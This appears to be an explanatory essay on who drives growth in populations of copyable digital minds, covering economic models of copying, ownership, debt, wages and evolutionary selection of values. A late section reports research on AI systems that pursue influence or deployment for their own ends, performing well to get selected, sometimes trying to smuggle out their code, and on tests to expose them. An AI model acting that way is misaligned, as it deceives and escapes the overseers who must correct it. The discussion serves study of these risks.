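# Who drives the growth of digital populations: owners who want copies or minds that want to replicate

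## Who decides whether a digital mind is copied

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. Some would be emulations, programs that reproduce the working of one particular human brain (also called uploads or ems), and others would be AI systems with no human original. The term applies whether or not the mind is conscious. Like other software, a digital mind can run on many machines at once, so its numbers can grow as fast as someone supplies the hardware. Economists and philosophers have written about that growth since at least 1994. Minds that want more of their own kind could drive it, as could people who want the work that copies do. Which matters more depends a good deal on who holds the right to copy, meaning the legal or practical power to decide whether to copy a mind.

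Suppose a skilled contract lawyer exists as an emulation, and a firm offers to pay for a thousand copies of her. The party that has to agree to this, the party that pays for the computers, and the party that receives the fees the copies earn need not be the same.

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) imagined a lawyer much like this one who is neutral about having more people like herself around. She keeps her spouse, her job and her favourite painting, while each copy starts from scratch. Hanson argued that she might still agree to be copied if she thought a copy's life would be worth living, which for her depends on whether its wages and any starting money would cover some minimum standard of living. Even a copy that starts out owing the price of its own hardware may be glad to exist, provided that contract lawyers earn enough. A thousand new lawyers can therefore appear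 even though the original had no wish for them.

Human parents usually want the child, agree to have it and pay for its upbringing, and what the child later earns stays in the family, where some of it may come back to them. These things don't always go together, even for humans. Bostrom (2004) pointed out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who simply wanted as many offspring as possible would do best to donate sperm, because other people would then pay to raise his children. With digital minds, wanting copies, consenting to them, paying for them and owning what they earn can each fall to a different party. A firm may want copies of a digital lawyer only to draft contracts, the lawyer may or may not have a veto, a bank may buy the hardware, and the fees can go to any of them or to the copies.

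### Three arrangements

The running cost of a copy is what its hardware, energy and upkeep cost per period. A buyer is anyone who pays for a copy's work, and so indirectly for its hardware. An owner is anyone other than the mind itself who holds the right to copy it. A mind that holds this right has a reservation income, the lowest income for a copy at which it will agree to be copied.

In the simplest arrangement, the lawyer owns herself and buys hardware with her savings because she values having copies, much as a couple decides to have a child. This is mind-driven copying, and its extent depends on how much she wants copies and how much money she has.

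A mind that owns herself may also borrow to pay for a copy. An investor puts up the money and the copy repays it out of wages, so the original's savings no longer limit her copying. Hanson thought such a deal might involve more risk-sharing than an ordinary loan, making it closer to a joint investment. Investors also gain a say in who is copied, because they can refuse to lend. Hanson also thought that with enough competition among uploads, a large fraction of their wages could go to repaying loans. A heavily indebted copy may therefore be little better off financially than an owned one, although the original could have refused to make it.

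In owner-driven copying, the owner of a digital mind holds the right to copy it. A firm that owns a digital lawyer, for example, makes another copy whenever it expects the copy's work to be worth more than the running cost, and it needs nobody's agreement.

| Arrangement | Why anyone makes a copy | Who must consent | Who pays for the hardware | Who keeps the earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mind owns itself and pays | The mind values having copies | The mind | The mind | The copy |
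| The mind owns itself and borrows | The investor expects repayment, and the mind finds the terms good enough | The mind and the investor | The investor, whom the copy repays | The copy, after repayment |
| An owner holds the right to copy | The work is worth more than it costs | The owner | The owner, out of what buyers pay | The owner |

If lawmakers do nothing, owners will decide whether digital minds are copied. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default, and makes a case for granting them some, such as the rights to hold property and make contracts. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky warned that if the rules let server owners run a copy of anyone, people could force copies to work or experiment on them. A good law would not remove the problem entirely, because copying also depends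 on physical control. Hanson warned that an upload who loses a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves in hidden places. He advised against treating uploads as property, partly because sharply segregated groups are more likely to rebel.

The legal form may matter less for some purposes than for others. In his book *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a world full of emulations ("ems"), Hanson (2016) allowed for many legal regimes and assumed only that someone usually creates an em to fill a job worth a few times its hardware cost. This assumption explains why the copy exists but not who decided to make it.

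### Selection, and why people have so few children

Selection makes some traits more common than others because their carriers multiply at different rates. It requires variation, inheritance and unequal copying. Suppose one emulated lawyer agrees to be copied at a very low income, another refuses, and their copies share their attitudes. If the first ends up with a thousand copies and the second with three, willingness to be copied at that income becomes far more common among lawyers, even if nobody intended this and neither lawyer wanted offspring.

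Humans are the obvious precedent for a population that decides its own reproduction, but an awkward one, because people in rich countries have fewer children than they could support. Replacement, the rate at which a population holds steady, is roughly 2.1 children per woman. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 1.46, with 0.7 in Korea and 2.8 in Israel, according to the OECD's *Fertility*. Humanity as a whole is likely below replacement as of 2026, which no earlier war or pandemic had caused, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026).

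Lack of money explains little of the decline in birth rates. In *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, the economists Kearney and Levine (2026) cite a review in which payments that raise a household's budget by 10 percent raise birth rates by 0.5 to 4.1 percent. In the United States, that would mean a rise from 1.62 children per woman to 1.69 at most. They attribute the decline to "shifting priorities". In a 2023 survey they use, 71 percent of American adults rated a career they enjoy as very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, and 26 percent said the same of having children. Singapore is one of Asia's most prosperous countries, yet its rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

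Bostrom argues that evolution gave people desires for sex and for raising children, but that most people have no great desire for reproductive success as such. When contraception arrived, these desires stopped producing large families. He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium and predicts that if technology and society froze in their present state, people would probably evolve either a direct wish for many offspring or an aversion to birth control. Hanson had earlier called the conflict between modern values and maximal growth "a temporary aberration". Both mention the Hutterites, a religious group in North America whose women have averaged about nine children.

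Collins and Page put numbers on the idea. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2018) they start from twin and family studies in which genetic differences account for roughly 20 to 40 percent of the variation in how many children people have. Their model changes average fertility from one generation to the next by

Δf = h² × (θ − f)

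Here f is the average number of children per woman, h² is the heritability (the share of variation due to genes), and θ is the average family size as the children would count it. θ is higher than f because a family of six is counted six times, once by each child, and a childless couple is not counted. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ exactly one more than f. A heritability of 0.3 therefore adds about 0.3 children per woman in every generation. Their median projection for Europe at the end of the century is 2.46 children per woman, against 1.83 in the same model without inheritance.

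Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) replied in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Under the heritability model, they observe, fertility rises continuously once a country has completed the shift to small families, but developed countries have seen no such rise over the past half century. Fertility is falling even where it is high. It fell in 46 of the 48 countries they examined and in all 16 subgroups of Indian women.

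Their other objection is that high-fertility groups lose members. Let F be the average number of daughters a woman in such a group has, and p the chance that a daughter keeps the group's ways. In the simplest model, where nobody converts into the group, it shrinks whenever p × F is less than 1. With 1.2 daughters each and an 80 percent chance of keeping them, the product is 0.96, so the group slowly dies out despite its large families. Hanson has come to a similar worry. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson still expects selection to raise fertility eventually, most likely through subcultures that are both fertile and closed off enough to stop their young people from leaving, but doubts that today's candidates keep enough of them.

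For humans the matter seems open. The inherited tendency is real, but it is weak and slow, and culture has so far outrun it.

### What copying changes

Software lacks nearly everything that makes human selection slow. A copy needs no childhood or schooling because it starts with the original's training. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) contrast the nine months it takes to produce a baby with the immediate replacement of a deleted mind by a finished one of the newest edition. They write that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one human lifetime.

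Bostrom's potential doubling time "of days or less" applies to copying alone and assumes that the hardware is already available. With that hardware, the firm could have its thousand lawyers the same afternoon. Sustained growth depends on how fast factories can build more hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom expect manufacturers to keep building it as long as its output covers its cost. In his 2016 book, Hanson estimated that an economy of emulations would double every few weeks, based partly on how long a factory takes to produce its own mass in goods. Even monthly doubling would be far faster than any human population growth. It would turn one lawyer into 1,024 in ten months, while a human group with 1.2 daughters per woman and no leakage needs about four generations, or more than a century, to double once.

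Digital minds differ from humans in inheritance as much as in speed. Human children resemble their parents only loosely, so p in the leakage formula is well below 1. A copy has the same memories and mental habits as the original, and Bostrom noted that a cautious operator can verify several times that the two are identical before running the copy. With p close to 1, the condition p × F < 1 rarely holds for a copy lineage (all the copies descended from one original mind) that gains copies faster than it loses them. The best argument against a rebound in human fertility therefore mostly doesn't apply to copies.

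It does not disappear entirely, because a copy matches the original only at the moment of copying and then has its own experiences. Bostrom lists growth, learning and new ideas among the ways unforeseen characters could arise even without copying errors, and Hanson expects values to drift with age and under extreme circumstances. But whoever holds the right to copy can limit that drift by returning to a stored version each time. Karnofsky describes digital people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keep only the most successful version and multiply it. A firm that owned the lawyer could do the same with her, using its own standard of success.

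### Numbers and values

The size of a digital population and the desires of its members can have separate causes. If the firm makes a thousand copies of Hanson's neutral lawyer, the population grows by a thousand, but the wish for offspring is no more common than before. Now suppose a data centre is full at a thousand minds, ten of which are eager to be copied. Whenever a place becomes free, a copy of an eager mind fills it. Eventually all thousand minds are eager to be copied, though the population is still the same size.

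Forecasts of digital populations differ in which cause they emphasize. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) starts from consumer demand and compares it with projected computing power, which is enough to meet it in most cases. This reasoning does not require digital minds to want anything. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, lists self-replication as a separate factor that would likely lead to runaway growth if people allowed it. It also lists factors that could limit growth, including a shortage of capital, government bans or rate limits, and limits that developers impose on themselves.

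Bostrom's argument that eager copiers would take over assumes "freely reproducing uploads". He argues that at least some people alive today would upload if they could and make many copies of themselves, and that their kind would then come to dominate. If uploads can reproduce freely, this is hard to fault as a short-run prediction, though Hanson expects those who copy themselves just to have copies to lose out in the long run. But the argument has a gap if minds cannot decide whether they are copied, because an eager mind would then have no more copies than a reluctant one with the same skills.

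When owners hold the right to copy minds and do so for the work those minds perform, a desire to replicate could still become more common in at least three ways. The desire might accompany a trait that buyers pay for, such as energy or ambition. A mind that owners copy heavily for other reasons might happen to have the desire, since a copy of a lawyer includes all her attitudes as well as her knowledge of contract law. Or minds that have the desire might find ways to influence the owner's decision or get around it.

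## Economic models: how many copies each arrangement produces

Hanson's neutral lawyer will never pay for a copy of herself, so no copy is made unless somebody else offers to pay. Hanson builds the rest of his argument on that offer. He first assumes that she considers only whether the copy's life would be worth living, then adds her feelings about having copies. She may like the company, and she will dislike having more competitors for her work. Both feelings help set her reservation income, below which she refuses the offer.

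As long as contract lawyers earn more than her reservation income, she has the same reason to accept a second copy or a hundredth as she had to accept the first, and so do her copies. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage, so she keeps agreeing until the wage falls to her reservation income. If another capable lawyer will accept less, that lawyer's copies push the wage down further. Hanson concludes that the wage should quickly fall to about the lowest level that any one such mind will accept. There will then be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the previous ones will have lost their jobs, and a large share of those working will be copies of the same person.

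Hanson allows that most uploads might refuse to reason this way. Their refusal wouldn't keep wages high, because the few who agree can fill any number of jobs. He explains in a footnote that "a few" means enough uploads that they can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high, and his argument depends on this condition.

Investors provide the money, and they lend as long as the wage leaves room for repayment. In a mailing-list message of July 2000, Hanson guessed that the first upload would cost less than a billion dollars, and that someone would pay for it because one upload could earn vast amounts. Copying can also spread to trades in which no upload has training. A lender will fund a copy that means to learn the trade if the wage covers the cost of learning on top of the copy's reservation income. The job market is mostly what slows copying, since people learn much of a job from co-workers.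 A large family of copies who all think alike may do badly in creative work, though Hanson suspects that a big standardised workforce would find it easier to build a reputation in contract law.

A population explosion needs lenders and a few consenting minds, but none of them has to want offspring. A fondness for copies would make a mind accept a lower income, but so would frugal habits or a strong love of life. Hanson expects growth to continue until almost no capable mind finds copies worth making at the going wage, or until copies cannot live on less. At that second limit, a lower standard of living would reduce their output so much that they couldn't afford even the lower standard. Investors can delay the first limit by choosing which minds to fund.

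### Debt and ownership in a growing economy

Hanson also put the argument into equations. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts from a standard growth model:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. L is labour, done by humans or by machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Investors can buy hardware to run as an ordinary computer or as a machine worker, and they buy machine workers until both uses earn the same. From then on, the wage falls with the price of computers. In Hanson's cautious example, general technology improves by 1 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years. Output then grows by 45 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent before machine workers arrive. Wages halve every two years, which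 implies that the number of workers, by then nearly all machines, doubles in under a year.

Investors have to recover their money from what the machines earn. Hanson notes that self-owning machines can repay it as debt, or investors can own the machines outright, and the model treats both cases alike. A correspondent objected that copies would buy things as well as work, which should keep wages up. Hanson replied, citing this model, that fully including the extra demand does not change the result.

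The match between debt and ownership, however, depends on the assumption that the machine population grows as fast as the demand for labour requires. Nobody in the model holds out for a better wage or keeps copies scarce to raise pay.

### A worked example

A small example with purely illustrative figures shows how much those two things can matter. Law firms will hire N copies of one lawyer at a daily wage of 100 − N/10 each, so a handful of copies would earn close to 100 apiece, and every further hundred lowers the wage by 10. Each copy costs 20 a day to run, and for now no other mind can do the work.

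Suppose several owners each hold the right to copy her. An owner gains from another copy whenever the wage is above 20, so they keep making copies until the wage, 100 − N/10, falls to 20, at 800 copies. All copies earn the same wage, so at that point none makes a profit for its owner.

If a single owner holds the right to make copies, daily profit is N × (80 − N/10). This peaks at 16,000 with 400 copies, when the wage is 60. A 401st copy would bring in 39.90 after its running cost, but it would also lower the earnings of the other 400 by 0.10 each, or 40 in all. Competing owners ignore most of that loss because it falls on their rivals.

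If the lawyer owns herself and wants each copy to have 30 a day above running cost, her reservation income is 50 a day, so she stops at 500 copies, where the wage is 50.

Finally, suppose she wants copies badly enough to give each of them 5 a day. A copy can then get by on a wage of 15, and she makes 850 copies. All of them earn that wage and need the subsidy, so she must find 4,250 a day from savings or other income. She has only 50 more copies than the competing owners made at no loss, and each extra copy costs her 85 a day.

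| Who decides | Copying stops when | Copies | Daily wage | Daily total above running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing owners | the wage equals running cost | 800 | 20 | 0 |
| A single owner | another copy would lower total profit | 400 | 60 | 16,000 |
| A self-owning mind that wants 30 above running cost | the wage falls to 50 | 500 | 50 | 15,000 |
| A self-owning mind that gives each copy 5 | the wage falls to 15 | 850 | 15 | −4,250 |

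Owner-driven copying can therefore produce fewer copies than mind-driven copying, even when the mind is fairly demanding. The lawyer would make fewer copies than the single owner only if she insisted on more than 40 a day above running cost. But owners also make the 800 copies, so the number depends both on who holds the right to copy and on whether anyone else can supply the same work.

Competition affects self-owning minds in much the same way. Suppose three equally good lawyers want 30, 15 and 5 above running cost. The most demanding would stop copying at 500, the next would bring the total to 650, and the least demanding would bring it to 750, at a wage of 25. This is the fall to the lowest acceptable wage that Hanson describes. The single owner is just as exposed to it, because the wage can't stay above 25 if a rival's copies will do the work for 25. The owner then does best to make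 about 750 copies and settle for a profit of 3,750 a day.

### Holding back copies for profit

An owner may need the higher wage to recover the cost of training. Hanson compared training uploads to writing software, where the first copy is expensive and each further copy is cheap. Suppose training the lawyer in the example cost 10 million. A single owner who makes 400 copies recovers the money in 625 days. Competing owners who make 800 never recover it, so nobody who expects that much competition would pay for the training.

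Hanson thought self-owning lineages might also limit copying. To control prices, some might decide centrally how many copies to make instead of leaving the choice to each copy. With 400 copies at a wage of 60, any one of them could add another that would earn nearly 40 above its running cost. The copy that did so would lose only 0.10 of its own wage, while the other 399 would together lose exactly as much as the newcomer gained. Each copy therefore has a reason to exceed the lineage's limit. Hanson suggested that informal mechanisms might be enough to enforce the limit in some lineages, but did not say what they would be.

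*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes one mechanism that might restrain copying. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Members start from the same saved state, which the group has tested at length for loyalty, and consent to deletion after a limited time, before their experiences can change their values. An improved emulation that copied itself as much as it could would soon drive wages down to subsistence and capture little of the value of the improvement. A superorganism could limit its copying to maximize its profit. Patents and copyrights might also restrain copying, but Shulman expects the incentive for piracy to be greater than for any software today, because emulation labour would be such a large share of business spending.

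If this works, a lineage that owns itself could stop at 400 copies, as the single owner does. The main doubt is whether its members would accept being deleted. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the original body and builds a copy elsewhere. Shulman concedes that the question concerned a person's own successor, whereas a member of a superorganism has to accept deletion in favour of copies that branched off earlier.

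Restraint is also profitable only while rivals lack the improvement. Shulman expects perfectly competitive markets to push emulations' wages down to the cost of renting their hardware, so that even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for computers.

### Who loses when wages fall

Ten years before Shulman's paper, the programmer Hal Finney had used the temptation to break ranks as an objection to Hanson's whole scenario. Hanson had written that the choices of heavily copied uploads show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer copy. Finney doubted this in his message *Re: Upload Economics* (2000). Each upload might prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars apiece to a million copies earning a thousand. Yet each is willing to make one or two more, perhaps because a third party pays it to, and these individually sensible decisions add up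 to the outcome none of them wanted, while people who never uploaded could grow rich.

Hanson replied that this harm is what economists call a pecuniary externality, a loss that reaches other people only through prices. When wages fall, whoever pays them gains, and the extra workers also produce something. The gains exceed the losses, so some redistribution would leave every upload and every human better off.

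The lawyer example shows how both men can be right. When the number of copies rises from 400 to 800, the daily wage drops from 60 to 20, and the original 400 together lose 16,000 a day. If the wage formula measures what each additional copy's work is worth to buyers, the buyers gain 24,000 a day. Of this, 16,000 is money they no longer pay the original copies, and 8,000 is the value of the new copies' work beyond their wages. The buyers could fully compensate the original copies and still come out ahead, but nothing in the market makes them do so.

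Robert Bradbury, another participant, asked why anyone would allow copies of their skills if the copies would compete with them. Hanson conceded that this kind of compensation is typically not arranged, though taxes or court settlements sometimes provide it. He added that people can protect themselves by owning a varied portfolio of assets, which seems more useful advice for the original than for a copy that starts out in debt.

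In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), an exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson argued more bluntly that keeping wages far above the cost of making uploads would mean preventing the vast majority of uploads from existing. In Finney's figures, 999,000 of the million copies would never exist. Hanson also questioned who counts as poor in such a world. Members of the most copied lineages have the least money each, but they are the richest uploads when counted by lineage, because they have the most copies.

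Formal work supports Hanson on the narrow point about wages. *Malthusian stagnation is efficient* (Córdoba and Liu, 2022) cites a model by Nerlove and colleagues in which competition leads to an efficient population even though a larger population lowers wages on a fixed amount of land. The result can differ when a harm bypasses prices, as pollution does. The supplement to *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) contains an example of an economy where such a harm, called a negative externality, leads to too many people.

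An efficient population can still be poor, however. Córdoba and Liu model families who care about their descendants and depend on a resource in fixed supply. They find that if the supply doubled, even a benevolent planner would double the population without raising consumption per person. Consumption per person depends instead on the cost of raising a child, because it makes sense to give more to people who are expensive to produce. If the same reasoning applied to copies, which are very cheap to produce, an efficient world could contain an enormous number of very poor ones.

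Hanson might not see that as a defect. He told Finney that the main way to argue against more people is to adopt an ethical rule such as maximising wealth per head, even if that leaves few people. Their remaining disagreement is more about ethics than economics.

### Who keeps the earnings

Investors will fund a copy only if they can count on some of its wages. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2013) study a human version of this problem in *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility*. They begin with an extreme example in which parents get no pleasure from children. Parents live for two periods. In the first they have some goods, which they can consume, save, or spend on producing children. In the second they live off their savings, but savings produce nothing without workers, and the only possible workers are the children.

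If children own everything they earn, no parent gains by having any, and one parent's children are too few to affect the economy. So nobody has children, output falls to zero, and the parents have nothing to live on in old age. If parents instead have a large enough claim on each child's wage, children become an investment, and parents keep having them until the claim divided by the cost of a child equals the return on savings. The parents are better off, and so are the children as long as they prefer living on the rest of their wages to not existing.

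Schoonbroodt and Tertilt extend this to an endless series of generations whose parents do care about their children. They represent ownership as a minimum transfer from parent to child, measured as a fraction of the child's wage. At −1 the parents may take the whole wage, at 0 the child keeps it, and above 0 the child has a claim on the parents' income. Births are efficient exactly when parents would not choose to give less than this minimum even if they could. Otherwise, fertility is too low by two standards.

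A-efficiency compares two outcomes by considering only the people alive in both. An outcome fails the test if another feasible outcome would make at least one of these people better off and none worse off. P-efficiency applies the same test to everyone who might ever live. For this test, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt assume that existing is always better than not existing.

Changing that assumption about the unborn removes much of the supposed inefficiency. Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth*, uses a rule under which adding a life worse than others in the same generation does not count as an improvement. Many outcomes in which children own their earnings are then P-efficient. Pérez-Nievas also points out that, under the alternative, parents who already have all the children they want at the required transfer gain by having more who receive less, so some people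 end up with fewer rights than their siblings. This bears on whether more births would be good, but doesn't affect the prediction that parents have fewer children when they have no claim on the children's wages.

Schoonbroodt and Tertilt trace the problem to a missing market. An unborn child cannot promise to repay its parents, and once born it has no reason to make the promise. Copying can supply that market, because the lawyer can sign the loan contract before she is copied, and the copy will remember signing it. The lender still needs a way to collect. Hanson proposed refusing loans to any upload whose copy family includes a deliberate defaulter, or lending to the family as a whole, and noted that the law would have to permit such terms. If it did not, self-owning minds could make only the copies they could pay for with their own money. In the worked example, the lawyer who is happy with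 30 above running cost might then have a handful of copies instead of 500. Whether debt is enforceable may affect the number of copies as much as who owns the mind.

### Who owns everything else

The subsidising lawyer needed 4,250 a day from somewhere. A mind that owned land or power stations would have such an income, and a model by the economist Anton Korinek shows how far it could go. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines alike. Both supply labour, both use up resources, and the numbers of each grow or shrink depending on how much each member gets. In the simplest version, output is

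Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. Humans and machines each have a subsistence level at which their numbers hold steady. Korinek works out which combinations of the two can last.

At one extreme, humans own the fixed resource. Machines multiply until one more adds only enough output to cover its own upkeep, which is also where the competing owners stopped. In Korinek's reading, humans may own the machines along with everything else, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke", owning only their labour. The number of machines is the same in both cases. If machines are productive enough relative to what they consume, this arrangement supports more humans than an economy without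 machines could.

At the other extreme, machines own the resource and spend its earnings on more machines. They multiply well past the point where a new machine adds enough output to cover its own upkeep, until maintaining them takes the economy's entire output. Korinek's equations imply that if the fixed resource earns half of all output, this extreme supports four times as much productivity-adjusted labour as the opposite one. In this model, the number of machines depends heavily on who owns land and energy, and legal freedom alone does not change it.

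The fourfold figure assumes that machines turn all of their income into more machines, because Korinek's growth function ties the number of machines directly to the resources they absorb. People in rich countries don't spend all of their income on having more children, as their low birth rates show. A digital mind that owned property and had similar preferences would spend much of its rent on other things and make fewer copies.

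In this model, as machine productivity keeps rising, human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless humans keep all the property, machines have no use for the resources that human consumption depends on, or machines cannot do without some form of human labour. A later version, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), adds that machines could gain resources within the market through higher productivity or greater patience, or outside it through superior intelligence or force. Machines would not need to be conscious for any of this to happen.

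An owner who copies for profit also has to know what the copies will do with the resources they receive. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a handbook chapter on markets in which AI systems act for themselves or for others, describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for humans or more machines. Some machines are "mutants" that multiply faster than they should. When nobody can reliably tell mutants from machines that work properly, prices no longer direct resources to where they are most useful. Mutants can then absorb resources even if no one chose to pay for their replication.

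## Evolutionary models: which values each arrangement spreads

Because a copy inherits the original's attitudes, whoever decides which minds to copy also decides, perhaps without meaning to, which attitudes become common. A formula from evolutionary biology makes it possible to compare the arrangements on this point. It comes from Price (1970), a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London. Without its term for imperfect inheritance, it is

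Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures some trait in each mind, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one round of copying to the next. A mind's copying success, w, is the number of minds it accounts for in the next round, including itself if it is still running. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when minds with more of the trait tend to have higher w. Dividing by average success, w̄, means that only relative success matters, so if every mind doubles, the population doubles but the average trait stays the same.

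The formula also applies outside genetics. Price gave the example of a course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. If the course changes nobody's IQ, the formula gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who finish. The omitted term covers systematic differences between parents and offspring. *The Price Equation Program* notes that the covariance accounts for the whole change when offspring match their parents exactly. A digital copy matches its original exactly when it is made, but may no longer match it a year later.

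Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation defines selection but predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to know exactly that. With digital minds, most of the disagreement is over what leads to a mind being copied.

Gardner also writes the covariance as how steeply success rises with the trait, multiplied by how much the trait varies. If every mind in a data centre starts from the same saved copy of a lawyer's mind, the trait does not vary. Selection then cannot change the trait's average, however many copies the owner makes.

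### Ten rounds of copying

Suppose half the minds in a population are eager, meaning they want more copies of themselves as an end in itself, and the other half are ordinary and have no such wish. The variable z is 1 for an eager mind and 0 for an ordinary one, so its average is the share of minds that are eager. All figures here are illustrative.

In the first arrangement, minds own nothing. Each round, owners fund 1.0 new copies per ordinary mind but only 0.8 per eager mind, because the eager ones are slightly less useful. Counting the minds already running, copying success is 2.0 for ordinary minds and 1.8 for eager ones. If the population starts evenly split, the average is 1.9, and the covariance between eagerness and copying success is ½ × ½ × (1.8 − 2.0), or −0.05. Dividing by 1.9 gives a fall of 2.6 percentage points in the eager share, to 47.4 percent after one round. After ten rounds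 it is 26 percent. The owners need not object to the wish for copies, or even know about it. The wish becomes rarer because the minds that have it are less useful, and its share would stay the same if they were as useful as the others.

Now the minds own themselves and pay for their own copies, which cost 1 each. Ordinary minds earn 1 per round and spend 10 percent of it on copies. Eager minds are worse at the job and earn only 0.9, but they spend 40 percent of it, which buys 0.36 copies. After ten rounds, 89 percent of the population is eager. Eager minds would gain share even if they earned much less, as long as they earned more than 0.25.

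In the final case, owners again decide which minds to copy, but the eager minds know that owners copy their best workers and work harder for that reason. Owners fund 1.1 copies per eager mind and 1.0 per ordinary mind. The eager share reaches 62 percent after ten rounds, although no mind has any say in whether it is copied.

| Who decides on copies | New copies per ordinary mind | New copies per eager mind | Eager share after ten rounds | What 100 minds become |
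|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, who find eager minds less useful | 1.0 | 0.8 | 26% | about 69,000 |
| Each mind, with its own money | 0.10 | 0.36 | 89% | about 1,200 |
| Owners, whom eager minds work harder to please | 1.0 | 1.1 | 62% | about 135,000 |

In the example, the wish for copies spreads fastest in the population that grows most slowly. The population sizes depend on how much owners spend, but how fast a value spreads is still separate from how fast the population grows, because the formula divides out overall growth.

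Equal starting shares favour the eager minds. If only one mind in a thousand is eager at the start, eager minds need 33 rounds to become a majority when minds pay for themselves, and 142 rounds when they have to impress owners. Owners couldn't keep doubling the population for 142 rounds, but the shares would shift in the same way in a full data centre, as long as each eager mind left 5 percent more successors than each ordinary one.

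Drift can keep eager minds in the population even under the owners who find them less useful. If 2 percent of the ordinary minds come to want copies of themselves every round, the eager share settles at 20 percent. Returning to a stored version each time would prevent most of this drift, so backups could matter as much as the owner's preferences.

### Working to be copied

When minds own nothing, a desire to replicate spreads only to the extent that it correlates with usefulness to owners. Owner demand may not eliminate the desire, mainly because the desire can itself be a reason to be useful, as in the table's last row. For example, a lawyer who wants a thousand copies of herself, and knows that the firm copies whoever drafts the best contracts, has a motive to draft them well that her colleagues lack.

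*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the same effect in the training of AI systems. Training strengthens whichever motivations inside a single system led to behaviour that scored well. A motivation gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to be selected. For instance, an AI that wants its developers to speak well of it will tend to act in ways that also get it deployed. An "influence-seeker", which wants influence after deployment for its own sake, has a reason to do well at anything that leads to that influence, including tasks nobody prepared it for. A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, argues that goals of this general kind are plausible because they are simple and need little indirect reasoning.

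The logic carries over to copying, though not exactly, since training changes one system and copying multiplies finished ones. The post's standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run and seeks deployment to achieve that. Similarly, a mind with almost any large, long-term aim could use more copies of itself. Owners who copy good workers might therefore multiply minds that want copies, minds that want something copies could achieve, and minds that just like the work, and have trouble telling the three apart.

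The formula gives 62 percent whatever the eager lawyer's extra effort consists of, but whether owners should mind depends on what she does. If she really drafts better contracts, the firm gets the better work it wants, at least until she finds an easier way to obtain copies, but if she picks easy cases to improve her record, the firm makes more copies of a worse lawyer.

Owners can test for this. The post describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. An AI that wants only reward accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to remove the tendency. An influence-seeker declines, because it might lose its place in deployment if it accepted. A firm could similarly offer its digital lawyer ten extra copies for padding a client's bill. An eager lawyer would take the offer and expose herself, while a patient one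 would refuse and get her copies later. Such tests may reduce the number of eager minds but leave the more calculating ones.

Eagerness may not be such an advantage. A mind with its own aims will sometimes act on them at the wrong moment, for example by trying to smuggle out its code, and be removed. The post also treats selection as one influence among several, since a system's starting dispositions may survive training that never pushed hard against them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives.

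In the worked example, eager minds lose 0.2 copies per round because they are less useful, so the desire to replicate spreads under owners only if extra effort gains them more than 0.2 copies per round. Nobody has measured the equivalent figures for real digital minds, and they could easily differ from one job to the next.

### What lenders and long horizons select for

Hanson (1994) considers how values would evolve among minds that own themselves but borrow to pay for copies. Few people with the skills to be productive uploads would now work for a bare subsistence, but he expects that as wages fall, the values of the few original uploads who would accept the least pay will soon dominate. He measures pay by the amount of work done, not by the hour, so these uploads could be fast workers as well as frugal ones.

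Lenders speed this up because they look ahead. They would seek out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", who have the best chance of repaying. They can also decline to fund a hard-to-please lineage, which blind selection would remove only after it failed.

Once the first few lineages have taken over, further change depends on new variation. Hanson expects some variation to come from minds drifting with age and hardship, and some from copies wanting to stand out. He says identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and he expects a member of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different. People could also alter minds with something like drugs or torture, starting each attempt from the same point. Hanson does not advocate this and suspects that ordinary variety will make it unnecessary, but he thinks that if it worked, someone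 would do it.

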